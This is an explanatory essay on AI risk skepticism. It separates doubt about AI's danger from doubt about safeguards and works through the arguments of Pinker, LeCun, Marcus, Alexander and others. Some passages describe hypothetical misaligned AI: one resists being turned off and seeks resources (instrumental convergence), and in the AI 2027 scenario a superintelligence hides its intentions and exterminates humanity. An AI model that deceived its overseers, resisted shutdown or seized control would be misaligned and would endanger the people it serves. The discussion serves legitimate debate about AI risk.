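# Doubting the danger and doubting the safeguards as two kinds of AI risk skepticism

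## What separates doubt about the danger from doubt about the safeguards?

AI risk skepticism is doubt about the case that advanced artificial intelligence endangers humanity. The case is roughly that AI systems will keep gaining capability, perhaps up to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People may misuse such systems, for example to design a biological weapon, or cause an accident with them. They may also lose control of systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find both routes throughout the literature. At worst, the outcome is an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on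 Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, cites estimates of 99 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

People may refuse to fund AI safety research because they think AI systems will never be dangerous, or because they think the systems will be lethal and no research will help. Both groups can be called skeptics, so the word alone doesn't show whether someone doubts the danger or the safeguards.

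The *hazard* is the harm that advanced AI would cause if no one added safeguards to those already in place. A *safeguard* is anything meant to prevent that harm, whether technical (training, testing, monitoring) or institutional (law, treaties, company rules). Much of the technical work aims at *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *Hazard skepticism* is doubt that the hazard is real, large or near. *Safeguard skepticism* means accepting the hazard but doubting that anyone can achieve adequate safeguards, in theory or in practice. *Safeguard confidence* is the view that overall risk is low because ordinary engineering and institutions will handle the hazard. People often mistake it for hazard skepticism because both lead to low estimates of overall risk.

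### Where the distinction comes from

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) borrows terms from disputes over climate science to name several kinds of doubter. An "AI risk skeptic" dismisses or questions the AI safety community's consensus on superintelligent AI. An "AI risk denier" goes further and rejects any concern, even about systems already in use. An "AI safety skeptic" accepts that the risk is real but doubts that anyone can achieve safe AI, "either in theory or at least in practice". The theoretical claim is much stronger than the practical one. A proof that no method could ever verify the behaviour of a superintelligent system would support the theoretical claim. Someone who believes that good methods exist but that companies in a race will skip them holds only the practical one.

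Yampolskiy defines safety skeptics by their acceptance of the risk, but later lists their view among objections to taking the risk seriously. The paper sorts these objections into six groups, and the taxonomy includes both "AI Can't be Safe" and "Superintelligence is Impossible". Both probably appear because the taxonomy covers reasons people give for not doing safety work, and people can cite either one. Yampolskiy responds to "AI Can't be Safe" that nobody knows whether the control problem has a solution, and that not trying is the first step towards failure.

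Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted the objections in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes at length. Russell writes that technical audiences respond to the subject with a "but", which comes in three kinds. Some people respond with denial, saying the problem cannot be real. Others respond with deflection, granting that the problem is real but arguing against trying to solve it, because it is unsolvable, other things matter more, or it is best not to mention it. Others offer an instant solution, which begins with "can't we just" and ends with something like putting the AI in a box.

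Denial in this sense is hazard skepticism, and the instant solution is a careless form of safeguard confidence. Deflection matches safeguard skepticism less well. Unsolvability is only one of deflection's three grounds, and the category ties the belief that the problem has no solution to the recommendation to leave it alone. Someone who thinks that nobody can make superintelligence safe may instead oppose building it. Russell himself rejects both doubts, calling the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable" in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the book.

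### A vocabulary that misleads

Yampolskiy's terms change meaning from one text to the next, and the two kinds of skeptic overlap even within the 2021 paper. That paper takes its definition of the risk skeptic from a 2019 chapter Yampolskiy wrote with Babcock and Kramár. Under that definition, a skeptic may doubt how likely the dangers are, how severe they would be, or the "practicality of devoting resources to safety research". Doubt about practicality is at least close to doubt about safeguards. Someone convinced that superintelligence will kill everyone, and that research cannot prevent it, meets the definitions of both risk skeptic and safety skeptic.

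Field takes the term "AI risk skepticism" from Yampolskiy and uses it for doubt about the scenarios in which highly capable AI does harm. In the next paragraph, Field refers to the same doubt when warning that "AI safety skepticism could be catastrophic". Yampolskiy, however, uses "AI safety skepticism" for the views of people who assume the danger is real.

Other writers distinguish degrees of doubt about the danger. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) say that denialists dismiss the idea that the dangers exist, while skeptics see some potential for harm but question its extent. Neither category includes doubt about safeguards. Denialists may even argue that rapid advances in AI will themselves reduce the risks, which is a kind of confidence in safeguards. In a wiki entry also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, Dakara and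 DavidW likewise limit the term to the view that the risks are overstated or misunderstood.

In policy circles, "skeptic" can also mean someone who doubts that AI is powerful. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, written by an artist for Tech Policy Press, calls AI fragile and "hopelessly stupid", and describes policy and legal conversations in which people apologise for sounding like skeptics before they raise such a point. Doubting AI's power is a reason for hazard skepticism, though a weak system can also do damage if it controls something important. Because the word is used so loosely, it is safer to look at what a writer doubts than to rely on the label.

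### The objection to "denial"

The word "denial" is also a problem because it assumes that the doubter is wrong. An opinion piece in Mind Matters (2026) drew on Merriam-Webster, Cambridge and Wikipedia to define denialism as the systematic rejection of established facts, evidence or consensus, "even when overwhelming proof exists". The piece was a response to Louis Rosenberg, the chief executive of Unanimous AI, who had used "AI denialism" against critics of AI, and it complained that the word makes disagreement sound like a moral failing. The same objection applies to AI risk, because calling someone a denier under this definition assumes that the danger is an established fact, which is what the two sides dispute.

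Yampolskiy concedes part of this. In the 2021 paper, Yampolskiy calls denying the risk from existing systems "pure denialism", pointing to harms in privacy, discrimination, crime and armed conflict. Most of the dispute over existential catastrophe is about future superintelligence, however, and there Yampolskiy accepts "skepticism" as the reasonable word, since the evidence is weaker and nobody can run safety tests on a system that does not exist.

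The appeal to consensus is weaker. Yampolskiy defines denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, and locates that consensus in the AI safety community "and beyond it". But people who enter a field because they are worried will tend to agree that there is something to worry about. When skeptics object that most AI researchers are unconcerned, Yampolskiy replies that this misreports the researchers' views, and that it would not matter even if it were accurate, because scientists do not settle facts by vote. The same reasoning applies to agreement among safety researchers.

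There is a case for calling the doubt "denial". Yampolskiy argues that climate change denial dangerously delayed government action, and that misplaced doubt about AI could likewise leave safety work short of resources. Some of the doubters also have money at stake, as tobacco and oil companies did. That might give them a motive to doubt, but they could still be right. Yampolskiy deserves credit for disclosing the opposite interest, which is that an AI safety researcher gains when the field flourishes. Russell's term "deflection" deserves the same suspicion as "denial", because it treats the judgment that a problem has no solution as evasion, when that judgment could be correct.

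### One probability or two

People who estimate the danger usually give a single figure, the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, which the field calls p(doom). Splitting the figure into two factors separates the doubts:

P(catastrophe) = P(hazard) × P(safeguards fail, given the hazard)

P(hazard) is the probability that advanced AI would cause an existential catastrophe if nobody added to the safeguards already in place. The other factor is the probability that, if so, whatever safeguards people add will fail to prevent the catastrophe. The equation is the ordinary rule for the probability that two things both happen. It leaves out catastrophes caused by the safeguards themselves, such as a war over enforcing a treaty.

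The condition "given the hazard" is easy to overlook. To answer the question about safeguards, a hazard skeptic has to imagine systems that are dangerous, even if such systems seem unlikely. Methods that keep today's chatbots polite may not show how well safeguards would work on dangerous systems.

Suppose one person thinks the hazard has a 2 percent probability and that safeguards, if needed, would have a 90 percent chance of failing. Their p(doom) is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent. Another person is 90 percent sure of the hazard but gives safeguards only a 2 percent chance of failing, so their p(doom) is also 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018. The two would appear to agree in a survey that recorded only p(doom).

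The two people would respond differently to new evidence. If a discovery convinced both that the probability of the hazard was 90 percent, the first person's estimate would rise to 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, forty-five times the old figure, while the second person's would not change. The second person would reach 0.81 only after losing faith in the safeguards. People in the debate would say the two have different *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of a larger question.

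With the same illustrative numbers, the possible combinations come to four:

| Probability of the hazard | Probability that safeguards fail, given the hazard | Probability of catastrophe | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | Hazard skepticism, with trust in safeguards |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | Both doubts: hazard skepticism, with distrust of safeguards |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | Safeguard confidence |
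| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | Safeguard skepticism |

A person can consistently hold both doubts, just as someone can think a flood improbable and the flood wall useless. The computer scientist Michael Littman came close to this position in a 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. Littman called it futile to study the safety of human-level AI seriously before anyone understands such AI, compared the attempt to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars, and described the context as "still absurdly speculative". His doubt about safeguards was about timing, and he did not say that they would never work.

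The clearest statement of confidence in safeguards is what Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Its proponents grant, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligence might arrive with goals opposed to human values. They argue that before such a system could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off, and that people could intervene at each of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether humans wouldn't notice the threat and turn the computers off.

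Swoboda and colleagues group this with quite different arguments against existential risk, although someone can make it while fully accepting the danger. When they set out its premises, the conclusion is only that humans have the *ability* to prevent the catastrophe. To justify a low p(doom), one must also claim that humans will use that ability.

Published models divide the probability into more parts, and the divisions do not always match the distinction between the two doubts. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if science hits a barrier, if the world bans the research, if powerful systems turn out to have goals that stop them from destroying humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable the ones that would. A scientific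 barrier and a ban both defeat the first premise, even though doubting that powerful AI is possible is hazard skepticism and a ban is a safeguard.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each route to survival fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. One of their invented characters, the "alignment fan", gives the four routes success chances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, so the probability of destruction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. Regrouping these numbers separates the two doubts. If only the first route, the scientific barrier, counts as the hazard question, the alignment fan puts the hazard at 0.9 and the chance that the other three routes all fail at 0.24. Differences between estimates also compound across the routes. A pessimist who gives every route a 10 percent chance of success arrives at a probability of destruction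 of 0.6561, and an optimist who gives every route 90 percent arrives at 0.0001, so the pessimist's figure is 6,561 times as high.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities: that AI able to outperform humans at every economically valuable task arrives (p₁), that it takes over the key decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned (p₃), and that an AI with good goals at the outset cannot be corrected when circumstances change (p₄). Since doom can come through bad goals or through good goals that go stale,

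p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who sets all four at 0.5 gets 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 percent. Someone certain that such AI will arrive, but fairly hopeful about keeping control of it, might choose 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 and get 0.09 + 0.105, or about 20 percent. Growiec and Prettner made up these profiles as illustrations. They knew of no study that had asked experts for the separate probabilities, and they stress that equal totals don't make scenarios equivalent, because the scenarios lead to different economic growth and welfare.

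### The baseline problem

Growiec and Prettner add that the prospects for alignment depend greatly on what people do now, including how much they invest in safety research. Their p₃ therefore combines how hard the problem is with a forecast of how much effort people will put into solving it. Many informal estimates of the hazard have the same flaw, because anyone who asks how dangerous AI will be has to imagine somebody building it, and most people imagine competent engineers.

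LeCun's best-known argument shows how this happens. In a post that Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun rejects the idea that a robot told to fetch coffee would destroy everything in its path. He argues that the urge to control resources comes from evolution and that nobody has a reason to build it into a machine, which is hazard skepticism. He then adds that the builders of such a robot would have to be extremely talented and also "extremely stupid and careless", since they would have left out the obvious safeguards. This is safeguard confidence, though it appears in an answer about the hazard. A near-zero estimate based on both arguments does not show how much risk would remain if the engineers were careless.

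Pinker's appeal to the "culture of safety in advanced societies" has the same structure. Russell replies that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. Pinker's reassurance therefore depends on the warnings he thinks are inappropriate.

If an estimate of AI risk already accounts for safeguards, a listener may count them twice. A forecaster might believe that AI with today's safeguards has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that ordinary engineering will prevent four-fifths of those catastrophes. Asked how dangerous AI is, the forecaster says 10 percent. A listener who takes this as P(hazard) and assumes that safeguards will fail only one time in five multiplies 0.10 by 0.20 and gets 2 percent, a fifth of the forecaster's estimate.

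Real statements can be misread this way. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who in 2019 gave a 90 percent likelihood of things going well "by default". That default included safeguards. In the same interview, Shah expected that AI systems would fail in lesser ways first and that people would presumably learn from those failures, as they did when unfair systems prompted research on fairness. The remaining 10 percent is therefore closer to a P(catastrophe) than to a P(hazard).

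No baseline separates the two kinds of doubt perfectly. A company that wants to sell an AI system must make it do roughly what customers mean, and Kruel, a critic of AI risk arguments, expects that pressure to eliminate systems that misunderstand people. Yampolskiy replies that a product can be better than its competitors and still be far from good, as with most software. Whether such product testing counts as a safeguard depends on whether anyone intends it to prevent catastrophe. Setting the baseline at safeguards already in place avoids having to imagine AI without any testing, but that baseline changes over time. A monitoring system that was a proposal in 2019 may be routine in 2026, so estimates from those two years would measure different remaining hazards. Survey designers can reduce the confusion by describing a *business as usual* scenario, in which existing practices continue and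 no one adds further AI-specific safeguards, before they ask for a number.

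## Why do some people doubt that advanced AI is dangerous?

AI could cause an existential catastrophe only if some system became powerful enough, if the system or someone using it acted to harm people, and if humanity could not withstand the harm. Hazard skeptics have doubted each of these conditions. Skeptics about *capability* argue that AI will not become that powerful, or not for a very long time. Skeptics about *motive* argue that a powerful system would have no reason to act against people, and skeptics about *impact* argue that humanity would survive even a powerful and hostile system.

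Many of these doubts came up in a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026. On September 20, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI risk. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling competitive debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool." He stood by his view that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous, including one in which a machine told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. Alexander (2026) replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker published a much longer essay in November.

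### Intelligence as a set of mechanisms

Pinker's main argument is about capability. In the passage Alexander quotes from the letter, Pinker complains that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally an all-knowing superintelligence. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

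In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) published an essay by Pinker, a reply, and Pinker's answer to the reply. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, so whether it is intelligent depends on the goal. He argues that the goal has to come from outside the system, and that no physical system can know every detail of the world. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future will bring no all-powerful superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane also rejects a single scale of intelligence.

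Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, admitted he had no definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If sped-up copies of John von Neumann and Jane Austen joined it and they all talked to one another, the original humans would have little to do except understand the results and carry them out. If thinking is a kind of computation, such a machine is possible in principle, and whether anyone can build it is an engineering question.

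Aaronson gave the example of an artificial Einstein that thinks much faster than the original. Pinker answered that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, including quantum physics, and that his remedy for war was a world government. Pinker also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra symbol in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster reaches theories only about ten symbols longer, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Scientists succeed through quality of thought, which lets them search the tiny region where true theories are likely to be. They also have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials. Aaronson replied that the example had already granted the machine Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before adding speed. That seems right, and it leaves the wait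 for experiments as the real limit. Aaronson had conceded this limit from the start, saying that the artificial Einstein would wait what felt like ages for each laboratory result.

Alexander says he doesn't need a theory of intelligence to make his argument. GPT-6, a recent OpenAI language model, is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and later models will be more intelligent still. Progress will level off eventually, but nobody has a good argument that it will level off just below human ability. Alexander adds that different mental abilities tend to go together. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern they call *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across primate species. The AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without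 specific training for those tasks. This last observation is the strongest evidence against Pinker's view, because he expected engineers to build separate gadgets for separate jobs and asked who would care whether the best automated driver could also babysit.

In 2022, Pinker compared *g*, the general factor of intelligence, to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. But a buyer can learn a lot from horsepower about whether next year's car will be faster, without understanding the engine. Pinker could still fairly say that no amount of horsepower makes a car fly, and that a rising average does not prove AI will gain an ability that every model so far has lacked.

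Alexander also holds Pinker to his past predictions, which he traces back to 2019. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was collecting simple questions that GPT-3 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Asked whether larger models would avoid such blunders, Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought huge training sets could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker remarked that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. He hedged these guesses, but they all underestimated AI. Pinker had also written in 2022 that even a model without the blunders would not be approaching general intelligence, a concept he considers meaningless. The failed predictions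 don't refute that argument, but if no performance could count as general intelligence, we learn little about what AI will be able to do from the claim that it won't have it.

### Testing the limits against mathematics

Aaronson had proposed a fairer test. He expected people to know far more by the end of the decade about how far language models could go, and he named original mathematical proofs as one sign to watch for. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander cites this result against Pinker. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours and that it had passed a computer check. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies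 having seen. Even on his account, the agents turned the method into a complete proof.

The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, just as the number of possible theories does, so the agents cannot have succeeded through speed alone. They must have searched where a proof was likely to be, which is the quality that Pinker said no speed-up could replace. His point about experiments still holds. Mathematics is the field where the need for experiments matters least, because a proof requires no accelerator or clinical trial. A system that can settle Navier–Stokes may still have to wait months to learn whether a drug works.

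Having to run experiments would slow a machine down but wouldn't necessarily make it safe. A system could do great damage with what people already know, for example by breaking into computers or designing a pathogen from published biology. Pinker argues that no system will be omniscient, but this would show that no system will be dangerous only if danger begins somewhere near omniscience. Yet humans came to dominate every other large animal while knowing very little physics.

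### Too far away to worry about

Others doubt that AI will become capable enough to be dangerous any time soon. In his March 2017 Scientific American article *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, wrote that AI had developed much more slowly than people predicted. He quoted Andrew Ng, then a vice president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, who compared the fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. On this view, human-level AI is decades or centuries away, nobody can usefully prepare for something so remote, and people should spend their effort elsewhere.

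Yampolskiy replies that safety methods may take even longer to develop than superintelligence, in which case the extra time is no reason to delay the work, because researchers will need it. Superintelligence might also arrive early. And a distant arrival date lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe only for a given period. Someone who expects a lethal superintelligence in 2300 can assign a tiny probability to catastrophe this century and a very high one overall.

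The mathematical results of 2026 have made the older version of this argument very hard to defend. Ng's comparison worked because nobody had set foot on Mars, whereas AI systems have now settled a question that human experts had failed to answer for generations. It is still unclear how well this ability carries over to other fields. A model can practise mathematics with almost perfect marking because a computer can check a proof. Nobody can mark a business strategy or a military campaign that way, so progress there might be slower.

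The more careful skeptics now argue about pace. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the outlook common among AI safety researchers into three claims: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so a skeptic can accept where AI is heading but reject the timetable. In "AI as Normal Technology", for instance, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades.

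Timetables also give skeptics something definite to attack. In his November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander and others published in April 2025. He points out that the forecasters had named 2027 as the single most likely year, which was then about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that their median dates were later. But in the passage he quotes, extinction comes in mid-2030. If 2027 passes quietly, the forecasters will have been wrong about the speed, but whether such systems are dangerous will still be an open question.

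### Machines without a will to power

Some skeptics doubt that AI would have a motive to seek control. In his argument about the coffee-fetching robot, Yann LeCun says that nobody has a reason to give a machine the urge for control that evolution gave humans. Pinker made a similar point in 2015, in a passage reproduced by Scientific American. He said that people who make fearful predictions about AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that AI might just as well develop along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

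Shermer added a biological explanation in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. A brain small enough to pass through the birth canal cannot calculate every danger in time, so animals evolved emotions such as anger and fear as shortcuts that make them act at once. A computer doesn't have this constraint, so it doesn't need emotions. The science writer Michael Chorost, whom Shermer cites, goes further and argues that a machine without feelings could not want anything. If it did acquire feelings, he says, it would have to live among humans who punish bad behaviour, and would learn that paving the Earth with solar panels is wrong before it was able to do so.

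The usual reply is that having a goal is enough to make a machine dangerous, even if it has no lust for power. In a book that Shermer summarises, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat argues that a superintelligent system pursuing almost any goal would seek energy and materials because they help, and would resist being turned off because it could not achieve its goal once off. Very different goals thus lead to the same intermediate steps, which AI safety researchers call *instrumental convergence*. Barrat compares the result to ploughing a field, where farmers destroy the dens of mice without hating the mice. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, accordingly complained that an earlier Skeptic article by Shermer had little to do with the problems that AI safety researchers study.

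The reply also works against Chorost. A chess program defends its king without feeling anything, so "wanting" in the relevant sense only means choosing actions that lead to some result. A machine could also know that people consider an act wrong without that knowledge affecting what it does. In the 2022 exchange, Pinker himself cites the philosopher David Hume for the premise of this objection, that goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent and that someone has to build them into a system. If so, greater intelligence will not by itself bring better goals, and Shermer's hope that a reasoning machine would move towards morality loses much of its support.

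LeCun and Barrat therefore disagree about whether a machine will have the goals its builders choose, which is a narrower question than whether it has instincts. LeCun assumes it will. But developers train current AI systems on examples and rewards rather than writing in goals line by line, and a system may learn something slightly different from what they intended. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, attributes to Alexander the claim that AI can have goals its builders did not intend, and compares this to people who generalise wrongly or find shortcuts to a reward. LeCun's argument is strong if training produces such goals rarely and only in small ways, but if it produces them often, the absence of an evolved will to power is little comfort.

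Neither outcome would settle whether misuse is dangerous, since a person can supply the motive that the machine lacks. Yampolskiy considers deliberately malevolent AI the strongest argument against skepticism, because ruling out one way AI could cause a disaster by accident doesn't stop someone who wants a disaster. Shermer allows that terrorists might program dangerous emotions into a machine but calls this a problem of human nature. He may be right about the cause, but people could still be killed.

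### A long chain of ifs

Shermer's first objection in 2017 was that every doomsday scenario depends on a long series of conditions, and that the failure of any one prevents the disaster. He quoted the robotics professor Alan Winfield, who listed five: people build AI equivalent to a human; it comes to understand fully how it works; it improves itself until it is superintelligent; it starts to consume resources, by accident or malice; and people fail to pull the plug. Winfield called the risk improbable, though not impossible. Pinker is harsher. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him accusing people worried about AI of building chains of abstract reasoning out of "one dubious assumption after another".

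This argument combines the others. Winfield's first three conditions concern capability, and the fourth concerns motive. The arithmetic is sound. If each condition has a 50 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. But at 90 percent each, it is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The number of conditions matters much less than the probability of each, and a long list makes it easy to give every condition a modest probability without asking how much the earlier ones have changed the odds. For example, a system that fully understands how it works is much more likely to be able to improve itself.

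A chain also describes only one route to disaster. Yampolskiy lists many others, including errors in design or training data and deliberate sabotage, and ruling out one does not rule out the rest. If there were ten independent routes, each with the 3.125 percent chance from the first calculation, the chance that at least one led to disaster would be 1 − (1 − 0.03125)¹⁰, or about 27 percent. Real routes overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, a skeptic who relies on the chain has to show that every route includes an unlikely step, or that all of them share one.

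Shermer also appeals to history, in which every prediction of apocalypse has failed. People who predicted the end of the world often reasoned poorly, and that is a fair reason for suspicion. But people could only ever observe failed predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

### From superintelligence to extinction

Marcus accepts more of the case for danger than the other skeptics do. He is a cognitive scientist who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic and was warning on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus does not believe that machines are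 trying to take over, or that they will be soon. Even if they were and nobody could unplug them, he argues, someone would still have to explain how a superintelligent system with a motive to kill every human being would do it, and he has never seen anyone explain this with any sophistication. He finds the best attempt, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, entertaining but unconvincing on this point, and says that people who predict doom know nothing about how wars work.

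This argument about impact has some force, because humans are numerous, widely scattered and hard to kill off completely. One answer is that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to say how. But the comparison assumes a lot, because chess has fixed rules and grandmasters have a long record of beating weak players, whereas no superintelligence has ever fought a war. Another answer is that an existential catastrophe does not require everyone to die. It would also be one if a few million survivors never regained control of their future, so Marcus demands more than the term requires when he asks for a path to complete annihilation.

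*AI 2027*, which Pinker ridiculed in November, describes how AI could wipe out humanity. In the scenario, a superintelligent system hides its intentions, cures most diseases, ends poverty, and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then spreads silent biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker sets the story beside Alexander's own estimate that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins, Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points" and argues that a machine that killed everyone would also destroy itself, because AI depends on chips and electricity that humans supply.

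That dependence is real today and is probably the best reason to doubt a sudden extinction in the near future, but it protects people only while it lasts. In the passage Pinker quotes, the machine builds its factories and power supply before it kills people. According to Robbins, Alexander answers that people will hand over the power. Whether they will depends on human decisions, so a definition of intelligence can't settle it.

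### Extinction talk as a distraction

Some critics object less to the prediction that AI is dangerous than to the effects of making it. Marcus argues that a decade of warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that a technology could kill everyone put in billions more. He says the people issuing the warnings have raised perhaps a billion dollars themselves, but none of the safety work they paid for has solved the core problem. Meanwhile, AI is already causing harm, and power is concentrating in a few companies.

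In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article for the November 2026 issue of Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He argues that companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no outsider can understand, and that journalists therefore treat employees such as Coxon as authorities on the fate of humanity. Ball says the proper response to these claims is to address their framing, not their probabilities. The Tech Policy Press essay quoted earlier adds that this framing could do damage, because officials who believe today's systems are a few years from superhuman intelligence may trust them with decisions about people that the systems are far too brittle to make.

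Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the warnings do not come only from companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the heads of the AI companies were issuing the same warnings before they had companies. These facts are good evidence against the theory that executives invented the danger to sell products. They do not count against Marcus's view, since he agrees that many people at the companies sincerely believe what they say and finds it terrifying that they carry on regardless. They only partly rebut Ball's view, since academics who publish at AI conferences may have absorbed the same story as everyone else in the field.

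The distraction argument is also about impact, but the impact of talking about extinction rather than of AI itself. It gives no reason to think the danger is small, because a story can serve a company's interests and still be true. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 50 percent could agree with Marcus that the warnings have backfired so far, and conclude that people should warn differently. The argument depends on an unstated premise, that extinction is too unlikely to deserve the attention it takes from other harms. That premise needs support from one of the arguments about capability, motive or impact. Marcus does supply one, that the path from superintelligence to extinction is missing. Ball's appeal to framing cannot support the premise, because a reader deciding how much attention the danger deserves needs some idea of how likely it is.

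### Safeguard confidence inside the doubts

Several of these skeptics argue that there is little danger but also rely on safeguards. Winfield's last condition, that people fail to pull the plug, is about what people would do to stop a machine, not what the machine would do. If each of his five conditions has a 50 percent chance of holding, the first four give the hazard a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, and the off switch lowers that to about 3 percent. Shermer's 2017 article also relies on safeguards. It ends with the assurance that there is plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems, which would be unnecessary if the machines posed no danger.

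In a passage from *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that Skeptic quotes, Pinker calls the doom scenarios self-refuting. He says they require humans "so gifted" that they can build an all-powerful AI and "so moronic" that they give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but wrecks the world through an elementary misunderstanding. In the point about misunderstanding, Pinker doubts the hazard itself, and one reply is that a machine might understand its makers perfectly and still pursue something else. His point about testing reflects confidence in safeguards. LeCun makes almost the same argument when he says that only builders who were "extremely stupid and careless" would leave out the obvious safeguards.

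| Holder | What the argument doubts about the hazard | What it trusts people to do |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Machines will seek control of resources | Include the obvious safeguards |
| Winfield | AI will reach human level, understand itself, improve itself and consume resources | Pull the plug |
| Shermer | Human-level AI will come soon | Build in checks at each stage |
| Pinker | A brilliant machine will blunder over its instructions | Test a system before giving it control |

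Taken on its own, LeCun's remark concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that a robot without the safeguards could be dangerous. Otherwise, it would not be stupid or careless to omit them. Here he is trusting the safeguards to prevent harm. A person can consistently believe both that machines will lack the drive and that engineers would contain it if it arose, but the two beliefs depend on different evidence.

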